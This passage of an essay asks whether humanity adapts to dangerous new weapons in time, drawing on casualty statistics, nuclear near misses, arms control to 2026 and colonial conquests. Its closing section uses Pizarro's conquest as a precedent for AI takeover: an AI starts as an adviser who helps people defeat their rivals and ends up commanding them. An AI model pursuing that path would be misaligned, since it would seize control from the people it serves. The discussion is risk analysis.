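| Second World War | 44,700 | 1,280.5 | 1.35 | 3.9 |

Between Napoleon and the Second World War, the firepower of such a force grew by a factor of about 233 and the area it occupied by a factor of about 215, so firepower per unit of area barely changed. This is the best numerical evidence that armies adapted to modern weapons, and it fits Stephen Biddle's account of how they did so.

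The Civil War and the First World War don't fit the pattern. In the 1850s armies adopted rifles that fired a pointed bullet accurately over several hundred yards, but in the Civil War both sides still fought in lines. Soldiers sometimes broke into small groups on their own initiative and ran from cover to cover, a sensible adaptation that their doctrine did not yet include. The rifle also forced the artillery farther back. Dupuy estimates that a Civil War rifle caused 1.84 times as many casualties as a Napoleonic musket, while a Napoleonic cannon caused 3.4 times as many as a Civil War cannon. The new rifle bullet caused 108,000 of the 144,000 Civil War casualties with a known cause.

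In the First World War soldiers were far more spread out than in any earlier war, but their weapons had improved even more. They were also too spread out for reserves on foot to reach them quickly. At about two miles an hour, reserves needed eight and a half hours to cross the area that 100,000 men occupied, which gives a measure of how hard it was for attackers to bring fresh troops forward. By the Second World War trucks had cut the journey to under four hours, although the area was twelve times as large. Dupuy suggested that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its index in millions, and that its reserves should be able to reach any point in about four hours.

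Dupuy's evidence for these rules is limited. He already believed that tactics suited weapons in the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War before he found that the ratio was similar in both. The pattern rests on two points on each side, and he did not test it on any other war. He himself called the calculations crude and tentative.

### Daily risk and longer battles

A larger set of battles gives a similar picture. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, analysed an army database of 660 battles between 1600 and 1982. For each campaign, Yigit worked out the average share of a force that became casualties in a day:

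| Period | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1620–1695 | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| 1695–1805 | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| 1805–1870 | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| 1871–1920 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 1920–1973 | 1.4% | 4.4% |

The fall was interrupted twice, when rates rose during the Napoleonic Wars and again around the time of the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War. Yigit attributes the second rise to the new rifle bullet. Each reversal lasted about thirty years, which is roughly consistent with HERO's lag, though two reversals are weak evidence.

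Yigit attributes the long decline mainly to greater dispersion. The thesis finds about 4,500 attackers per square kilometre in Napoleonic battles, 345 in the First World War, 73 in the Second and 35 in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. The Napoleonic figure is close to Dupuy's, but the one for the Second World War is about three times as high. Yigit knew how wide each front was but not how deep, so the areas are estimates that use a single depth for every battle in a war. For the Second World War this depth was 57 kilometres, which the thesis applies even to Iwo Jima, an island about eight kilometres long.

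The percentages also depend on who is counted. A large modern force includes cooks, clerks, drivers and mechanics, most of whom work far from the fighting. Counting them lowers the casualty rate without making infantrymen any safer. HERO reproduced older figures for hard-fought battles between 1630 and 1811, in which forces of 8,000 to 9,000 men lost about 18% and forces of more than 130,000 lost about 10%. Armies grew over the centuries when casualty rates fell, so some of the decline in the table probably comes from size alone.

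HERO's list of losses by era could wrongly suggest that battles became no safer after Napoleon, because its figures for the two world wars are not averages. It gives 15% for the winners and 20% for the losers of Napoleonic battles, then 20.5% for the First World War and 18% for the Second. The last two figures are the daily losses of heavily engaged American units at the height of the Meuse-Argonne offensive in 1918 and in Normandy in 1944. They show that an infantry unit in the worst of the fighting could still lose men as fast as one of Napoleon's.

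Battles also got longer, so soldiers faced the lower daily risk on many more days. A seventeenth-century battle was usually over in a day, and the survivors might not fight another for months, while soldiers in the twentieth century could be under fire for weeks. A defending force that loses 4.4% of its remaining men every day loses 26% in about seven days, as much as a defender in Yigit's earliest period lost in one. It loses half in a little more than two weeks.

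Casualties also depend on the number of soldiers, and roughly equal that number multiplied by the daily risk and the number of days of fighting. An army of 100,000 that loses 15% in a single day suffers 15,000 casualties. An army that keeps a million men in the field for thirty days at a tenth of that daily risk, replacing its losses, suffers 450,000. This is how about 10 million soldiers could die in the First World War even though the average daily risk was lower than in the wars of the seventeenth century.

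None of these figures includes civilians. HERO defined a casualty as a man who was present for duty at the start of a battle and out of it by the end. The Thirty Years' War had heavy battle losses by that definition, but most of the several million people who died in the war were civilians, and hunger and disease killed far more of them than weapons did. In the Second World War, when the daily risk to soldiers was among the lowest in the table, civilians made up more than half of the dead.

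### Has war declined?

Whether people have become safer from war overall is a separate and much more heatedly debated question. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. For war, he pointed out that great powers had not fought each other directly since the Korean War and that the rate of deaths had fallen. At the peak of the Second World War, combat killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world per year. The rate was below 30 by the Korean War and less than 1 in the first decade of this century. It has risen since, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, but is still far below the levels of the 1940s.

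Pinker divides deaths by world population to estimate how likely a person was to die violently. The Second World War killed around 55 million people, more than any other war, but it ranks ninth on his adjusted list. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China ranks first, with 36 million deaths, equivalent to more than 400 million in the mid-twentieth century. The 36 million figure is the difference between Chinese censuses taken before and after the rebellion. The government had lost control of much of the country in between, so many of the missing people were probably alive but uncounted. Early data like this can make the past look much more violent than it was, and can also leave out wars that nobody recorded.

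Most of Pinker's statistical critics instead question how much a few decades of relative peace can prove. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the larger ones roughly follow a power law. Among these, the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers falls in proportion to x^−0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Under such a distribution, a handful of wars account for most of the deaths, and a long period without one of them can easily be luck.

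Clauset tested whether the risk of war has fallen since 1945 by simulating many histories in which the risk never changed. Periods as peaceful as the one after 1945 occurred quite often, as did periods as violent as the one that included both world wars. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Large wars are so rare that even a real decline in risk would take more than a century to detect, so these results don't show that the risk has stayed the same.

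*On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) covers about two thousand years of wars, including civil wars, and finds no trend in the time between very large ones. To allow for unreliable records, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb repeated the analysis with different casualty estimates and with some wars left out. Wars that killed at least 10 million people came about a century apart on average. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of going eighty years without one is e^−0.8, or about 45%.

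Cirillo and Taleb's other result matters more for the argument about survival. They calculated the expected average death toll of very large wars from the shape of the distribution, given that a war cannot kill more people than there are, and found it considerably higher than the average of the wars that have happened. The worst events are so rare that a historical sample usually contains too few of them, so anyone who judges the danger from past averages will underestimate it.

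Pinker can reply that he never said a great war had become impossible. His book explains the power law of war sizes and presents the decline as a past event whose causes could stop working. On that reading, he and his critics agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Deaths per head did fall after 1945, but the critics deny that this fall alone is strong evidence about the next eighty years. An optimist about AI needs the stronger claim that it is, because the optimist is making a prediction.

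In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that deaths as a share of world population are a poor measure of how warlike countries are, because population growth in a distant country lowers the share without making anyone else more peaceful. He separately measured how often countries that were in a position to fight each other used force, and how deadly their wars became relative to their own populations. He found that countries did not use force less often after 1945, but they did after the Cold War ended. He found no sign that wars, once started, had become less likely to escalate.

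Even a complete record would not show how people would cope with a war larger than any so far. Ropp raised this problem in his paper for HERO. He wrote that industrial societies had survived two world wars and recovered remarkably well, but that their recoveries had relied on massive help from undamaged areas. He did not think anyone knew how much damage such a society could withstand without that help.

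## The nuclear record and its near misses

Nuclear weapons are the closest humanity has come to a test of whether it can cope with a weapon that could kill everyone. The avoidance of nuclear war is therefore the optimists' best evidence, but only if people avoided it because they learned to handle the bomb, and not mainly by luck.

A full nuclear war might not have caused extinction either. In a 2022 study in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia. That would still leave survivors, but an optimist would not count the loss of most of humanity as successful adaptation.

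The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization judged in 1964 that the atomic bomb was the first weapon to change the international balance of power by its lethality alone. Earlier weapons did so only after an army had built a new way of fighting around them. Hitler's threat to bomb cities in the late 1930s came closest to an exception, but it was only one of several reasons other governments gave way to him. The organization also believed that nuclear weapons, merely by existing, had kept a military balance in central Europe, even though the communist side had far more ground forces.

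No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, so armies couldn't learn to use them in the usual way, by fighting with them. People had to adapt through calculation, exercises and scares. At the time of the Berlin blockade in 1948, the United States still had no tactics or doctrine for using nuclear weapons in ground combat, and the army made its first serious attempt to develop them a year later.

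### How long adaptation took

The idea of deterrence came first. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have to prevent them. If two countries can each destroy the other, neither gains by attacking. But deterrence works only if a country can still hit back after a surprise attack, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, calculated that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most American bombers at their overseas bases. Forces that vulnerable give both sides a reason to strike first. The United States solved this problem by hiding nuclear missiles in submarines.

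| Measure | Date | Years after 1945 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American patrol by a submarine with nuclear missiles | November 1960 | 15 | Fear of a surprise attack on bomber bases |
| Order to put locks on American warheads in Europe | June 1962 | 17 | A 1960 visit by members of Congress, who found the weapons poorly guarded |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | August 1963 | 18 | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
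| Ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | August 1963 | 18 | Radioactive fallout from a 1954 test, then the Cuban crisis |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | 23 to 25 | French and Chinese bombs |
| First limits on long-range missiles and missile defences | May 1972 | 27 | A costly arms race that neither side was winning |
| Ban on American and Soviet medium-range missiles | December 1987 | 42 | New missiles in Europe |
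| First treaty to cut long-range arsenals | July 1991 | 46 | The end of the Cold War |

The locks keep a warhead from working until someone enters a code. Engineers developed them to prevent unauthorized use of American weapons stationed overseas, according to an internal history by William Stevens, who spent some 30 years on weapon safety at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, got the government to release the history. The hotline solved the simpler problem of slow communication. During the Cuban crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

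Governments acted quickly when a measure required little sacrifice and a crisis had just scared them. The hotline took ten months. Measures that required them to give up weapons took decades. Most of the early ones came 15 to 27 years after the bomb, which happens to be close to HERO's figure of 20 years for assimilating a weapon, although these were mostly political changes. The lag was dangerous because the worst crisis came in the middle of it. In October 1962 there was no hotline and no treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and the order for locks was four months old.

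The results were still impressive. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Neither outcome seems likely without the treaties, though the stockpile kept growing for fourteen years after the first limits.

### Two bombs in North Carolina

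A near miss is an incident that could have led to nuclear use but did not. One of the best documented occurred on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was more than 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

Engineers at Sandia worked out from the wreckage what each bomb had done. The crew could arm a bomb's generator by pulling a cord in the cockpit that removed a safety pin. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the pin out of one bomb. The bomb fell from the bay and its generator supplied power. Switches that respond to air pressure closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb didn't explode because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still in the safe position.

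The other bomb's parachute stayed shut, which stopped the arming sequence early. But according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the shock of the crash turned this bomb's safety switch to the armed position and damaged the contacts the switch needed to work. So the failures that together might have caused an explosion occurred that night in different bombs.

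Experts disagree more about how to interpret these facts than about the facts themselves. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes an engineer in a film that Sandia made for its own staff, who says some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch had operated. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) finds the second reading more persuasive, partly because the film mentions some thirty other incidents in which this kind of switch had operated by accident. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues in 1963 that only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion.

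One bomb would not have ended civilisation, but a Sandia study had warned in 1959 that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war. The air force still kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock for another seven years. It stopped only after two more bombers had crashed, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

The engineers then set a standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the arsenal should be no more than one in a million per year. In the mid-1970s they found that they could not calculate how unsafe the weapons were in a fire or a crash. Senior officials responsible for the weapons decided that more studies would do for the time being because no accidental explosion had happened yet, a clear case of survivorship bias. Stevens recalled that Sandia staff brought a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to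 their briefings, and that some defence officials reacted with fury. The Defense Department did not accept the engineers' main recommendations, even in principle, until 1979.

### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. It blockaded the island and prepared to invade. American intelligence never detected the warheads, which were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). American officials also did not know that four Soviet submarines heading to the area each carried a nuclear torpedo.

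On 27 October American ships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team on board, described the scene in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost empty, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After a louder explosion he shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Then he calmed down, consulted the political officer and the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

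Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get down the ladder quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

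Neither man describes the popular version of the story, in which three officers vote and Arkhipov alone refuses. Peace News maintains that Savitsky needed the consent of both other senior officers, and that Arkhipov probably helped change his mind. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He was angry that it had come out, avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo and left out his own part, as the National Security Archive (2022) notes. The commanders had also left the incident out of their December 1962 draft report to Moscow, so historians have to rely on recollections from decades later. In every version, the outcome depended on a few exhausted men and not on any safeguard a government had designed for such a situation.

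### Two false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked data directly from the satellites and radars that would have detected a real launch. These had detected nothing, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

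The screens had been showing data from a simulated attack. Early reports blamed an operator who had loaded a training tape, while later explanations described a software test that had somehow got into the live system. Historians are also unsure of the date of a famous story in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 incoming missiles. It may belong to June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another false alarm. By then the air force was already moving its tests to a separate site, which prevented another mix-up with test data but could not prevent a chip from failing.

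The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre for the country's new early-warning satellites, which reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Several minutes later, ground radars showed that nothing was coming. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

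Petrov could not have launched anything, though newspapers often call him the man who saved the world. The Russian government has said that no one would have ordered a launch on the evidence of a single warning system. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, also thinks Soviet commanders would have waited for radar confirmation. This is plausible, though they would have had only a few minutes to decide, at a time when their leaders seriously feared a surprise attack. Historians rely mainly on the accounts of Petrov and his former commander, since Russia has not opened its records of the incident.

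The NORAD alarm best supports the argument that the safeguards worked, because officers followed a procedure and independent sensors contradicted the faulty display. Petrov's decision depended more on his own good sense, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

### What the studies of accidents found

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American record and compared two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, such organisations can be extremely safe if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems that leave little time to correct an error.

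Sagan expected the nuclear forces to support the optimistic theory, because they had money, discipline and an excellent safety record. Instead he found many near misses that the military had hidden or forgotten. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm signal pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights to stop them.

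He also found that backups can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was watching an early-warning station so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If its bombs had exploded near the station, they would have destroyed both the station and the bomber, which would have looked just like the attack the crew was watching for.

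Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani described thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a wider review published in 2014 by Chatham House, a research institute in London. They concluded that individual judgement, sometimes exercised against the rules, had often prevented disaster. Their list includes both technical false alarms and crises in which leaders may have considered using nuclear weapons on purpose, such as the conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. In 2018, Seth Baum and colleagues used a different definition and counted sixty incidents. Both lists probably miss many incidents, since the United States has released far more records than any other nuclear power.

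### Estimates of the yearly risk

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, published an estimate in 2008 of the yearly chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He multiplied four numbers:

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

The 0.06 is the yearly rate of events that could have led to such a crisis, based on three in fifty years, and the 1/3 is the share of those events that did. Hellman then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead someone to use a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this would grow into a full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of between one in 5,000 and one in 200 per year. The first two numbers are based on only three events, and there are no events from which to estimate the last two because no crisis has ever gone that far.

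People who lived through the Cuban crisis also disagreed about how dangerous it was. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had sat in the same meetings but later thought the chance was more like one in a hundred.

Anthony Barrett and colleagues (2013) estimated only the risk of war by mistake between the United States and Russia. They listed the steps by which a false alarm could lead to a launch and gave each a probability, using the record of American false alarms where they could. Their central estimate was around 1% a year, with a very wide range of uncertainty. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, or about 0.25% a year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests,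 gave a 1% chance, or about 0.05% a year.

These studies define the event differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they imply very different long-term risks. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, the chance of a nuclear war within 75 years is about 53%, compared with under 4% if it stays at 0.05%. Eighty years without a nuclear war rule out very high yearly risks but don't show which of these figures is right.

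### Luck, deterrence or a taboo

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz gave the credit to deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with bearable losses, and they often miscalculate. He thought nuclear weapons make that mistake almost impossible, because any leader can see that even a few warheads would destroy more than a victory could gain. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war less likely. The Cuban crisis partly supports him, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

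Deterrence can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that a moral norm had grown up against using nuclear weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower could still say publicly that he saw no reason not to use them just like a bullet. By the Vietnam War, officials treated using them as close to unthinkable. Generals also had practical reasons for restraint, since they often struggled to find suitable targets. The moral norm may be weaker among the public. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans they surveyed would support a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

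Benoît Pelopidas, a contributor to the Chatham House review, thinks both explanations leave out luck. In a 2017 article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, he argued that some disasters were avoided for reasons unrelated to anyone's control over the weapons, or even because that control failed. Officials and scholars then treat the good outcome as proof that the weapons were under control, which makes them overconfident in the next crisis. B-59 is a good example, because Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the four submarines and no one put him on that one to restrain its captain.

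Waltz's supporters can reply that an accident need not lead to war, because leaders with everything to lose will look for reasons not to respond. The false alarms partly support this. Petrov doubted his screen because a five-missile attack made no sense when the Americans knew the Soviet Union would retaliate. So deterrence can make a false alarm easier to recognise. But this works best in quiet times. During a crisis like the one over Cuba, people expect an attack, so a false alarm is much more believable.

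The three explanations mostly apply to different dangers. Deterrence is the best explanation of why neither superpower deliberately attacked the other, and the taboo helps to explain why countries without the bomb were spared nuclear attack. Neither did much to stop a bomb from exploding in North Carolina, where a safety switch helped but engineers had good reason not to rely on it. An optimist can fairly claim that people adapted to nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to claim that they adapted in time, because they still needed luck while they were learning.

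### Arms control in 2026

Some of this adaptation has since lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to *After New START* (2026), its expiry left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the two governments had extended the treaty in 2021 with only days to spare, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

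Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits informally, but the United States let the treaty lapse without replying (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The American government wants a new agreement that includes China. Thomas DiNanno, the official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. He has a point, because China's arsenal is growing quickly and New START did nothing to limit it. But dropping the old limits before negotiating new ones leaves all three countries free to expand their arsenals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both Washington and Moscow seem ready to deploy more weapons.

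On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five main nuclear powers had endorsed the same words in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it a hopeful sign that China's president, Xi Jinping, did not repeat his country's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

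The declaration set no timetable, and the three leaders announced no arms-control talks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the five powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without any concrete progress on disarmament, and proposed that they freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

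## Cases the usual list leaves out

In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a friend shows the sceptic Diagoras a temple's many pictures of people who prayed in a storm at sea and survived. Diagoras replies that nobody painted the people who drowned. They may have prayed just as hard, so the pictures are no evidence that prayer works. The friend's mistake is survivorship bias, judging a risk only from the cases that survived it.

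The usual list of machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear bombs leaves out societies that met a new weapon and could not respond to it in time, which makes the record look better than it was. It also leaves out weapons that experts wrongly expected to transform war, which makes new weapons look more dangerous than they usually turn out to be.

### The Musket Wars

Muskets did little to help the first Māori who used them in battle. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north of New Zealand, took some into a fight with Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons. Ngāti Whātua laid a good ambush and won. The early guns were unreliable and slow to reload, so a trained warrior with a club was more dangerous than one with a musket.

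Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets anyway, and from 1818 their war parties devastated tribes across the North Island. In 1821 their leader, Hongi Hika, acquired 300 more on his way home from a visit to England. Over the next few years he led large armies as far south as Rotorua. His opponents retreated into their pā, or fortified villages, but still lost.

*The musket-wars period*, an article in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, estimates that around 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, though nobody knows the actual number. NZHistory, a government website, estimates the total population at perhaps 100,000. So about 20% of the population died, compared with roughly 3.5% of France's in the First World War. Both New Zealand figures are rough, and the deaths came over decades instead of four years. But even if the true toll was half as high, it was a larger share of the population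 than France lost. Many others became slaves or refugees.

The tribes under attack did adapt. They bought muskets and rebuilt their pā to withstand musket fire, and by the early 1830s nobody could win easily any more. This took about fifteen years from the first big raids, less than the twenty that HERO thought normal for assimilating a new weapon. These tribes learned fast by the standards of professional armies, but they still suffered enormous losses.

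Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the musket. Angela Ballara argues that the wars were about custom and old scores and would have happened without muskets, though with fewer deaths. She and James Belich think the potato did more than the musket to cause the bloodshed. Growing the traditional sweet potato involved rituals, so men had to do it, which left them less time for war. Women and slaves could grow the European potato, which also produced more food per hectare. Te Ara explains that tribes carried the surplus on long campaigns or sold it to buy guns. If Ballara and Belich are right, the potato was the most destructive new technology in New Zealand, and nobody would have thought to prepare for it.

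The worst case came in 1835, when two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres to the east. The Moriori who lived there had outlawed killing centuries earlier, and when they met to discuss the invasion, they decided to keep to their law. Killing, enslavement and disease reduced their number from about 1,700 in 1835 to about a hundred in 1862. The Moriori also survived in the loosest sense, since Moriori people still live on the islands today.

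### Maxim guns against the Ndebele

The usual list places the machine gun in the trenches of the First World War, where both sides had it. About twenty years earlier, in October 1893, the British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes controlled, used Maxim guns to invade the Ndebele kingdom, which had no machine guns. The kingdom, in the west of what is now Zimbabwe, had perhaps 100,000 to 120,000 people. Its king, Lobengula, had not wanted a war and was asking to negotiate.

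On 25 October between 5,000 and 6,000 Ndebele attacked the Company's camp at the Shangani River. An opinion article summarised in OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready* puts the Ndebele dead at 1,500 and treats the battle as a forerunner of today's AI weapons. The real toll was probably lower. *Cecil Rhodes*, a detailed study of Rhodes's record by his Oxford college, Oriel, finds that most sources give 500 to 600 casualties. A week later some 7,000 Ndebele attacked at Bembesi, and about 800 died in little more than an hour. The Company lost four men. Its troops occupied the capital, Bulawayo, about ten days after the first battle.

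The Ndebele had plenty of rifles but had not changed their tactics to suit them. They still attacked in a mass, with a centre that charged and two wings that tried to surround the enemy. According to the Zimbabwe Field Guide, Lobengula had ordered his regiments to attack at river crossings, and the men who charged the camp at Bembesi were defying him. In December the Ndebele caught a patrol of 34 men that had no machine gun and killed them all. Even so, they lost perhaps 300 to 400 of their own men, so the Maxim was not the only cause of their heavy losses.

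The Maxim gun decided the war against the Ndebele in ten days, but the winners did most of the damage afterwards. Oriel College estimates that the fighting killed 3,000 to 4,000 Ndebele, or about 3% of the population, and that hunger and disease killed at least as many again. The Ndebele had owned at least 200,000 cattle before the war. The Company, its volunteers, traders and neighbouring peoples took so many that only about 74,000 were left at an official count in 1895, and the Company kept 33,000 of those. Settlers marked out more than 1,000 large farms around Bulawayo.

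When the Ndebele rose against the British South Africa Company in 1896, they fought from cover in the Matopos hills, and Rhodes had to negotiate with their chiefs. African casualties fell from about 40 for every white casualty in 1893 to between 20 and 30 in 1896–97, though the later figures also include the Shona, who rose as well, and the settlers who died when the rising began. The Ndebele took only three years to find a better way to fight machine guns, about as long as European armies took after 1914. But their kingdom no longer existed, and Zimbabwe did not become independent under majority rule until 1980.

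### States that ceased to exist

Two disasters could be exceptions, so it helps to count more cases. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies state death, which she defines in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in all. In *State Death*, Fazal writes that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

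New weapons did not cause all of these deaths, and some states merged with others by choice. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the state in the middle. The connection between a state's power and its survival was weak. That is a problem for the view that states last because they keep up with new weapons, since a well-armed state could still lie between two rivals.

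Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945, which she attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. This decline is one of the best examples of successful political adaptation, and optimists should make more of it than they do. But *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to seize parts of other states remained far more common than scholars had thought. Fazal now believes that the norm is crumbling, and sees Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as its worst recent violation.

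The nineteenth-century figures also have a survivorship problem. The list most researchers use includes only states that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. For 1820, it has just 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. In a 2025 book, Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. The usual list therefore leaves out most of the states that Europeans went on to conquer, partly because Europeans had not sent them diplomats.

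*States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), which introduces the current version of Butcher and Griffiths's data, identifies 482 states between 1816 and 2016. The world now has about 195, so well over half have gone. Some ended far more gently than others. The list in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) includes the kingdom of Benin, which British troops captured and burned in 1897, and the German city of Lübeck, which joined a federation under Prussia in 1866. Ngāpuhi's entry ends in 1835 with northern chiefs signing a joint declaration of independence, not with a defeat. Many of the states that had disappeared came back, usually when colonial rule ended, as Korea and Cambodia did. The data show that states have often failed to survive, but they can't show how often a new weapon was the reason.

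### Conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

Some people who worry about AI cite the European conquests as a precedent, to counter the common view that an AI could take over the world only if it were more powerful than everyone else combined. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru were far less powerful than that. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby. Pizarro's men ambushed and captured the emperor, collected a huge ransom in gold and then executed him. They took the Inca capital, Cuzco, in 1533.

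On this view, superior weapons only partly explain the Spanish conquests, because horses, steel and a few guns did not make the Spanish invincible. They were also experienced conquerors and good at turning local people against one another. An AI might likewise need only a modest lead in technology and planning. It could start by advising people who wanted to defeat their rivals and end up commanding the people it advised.

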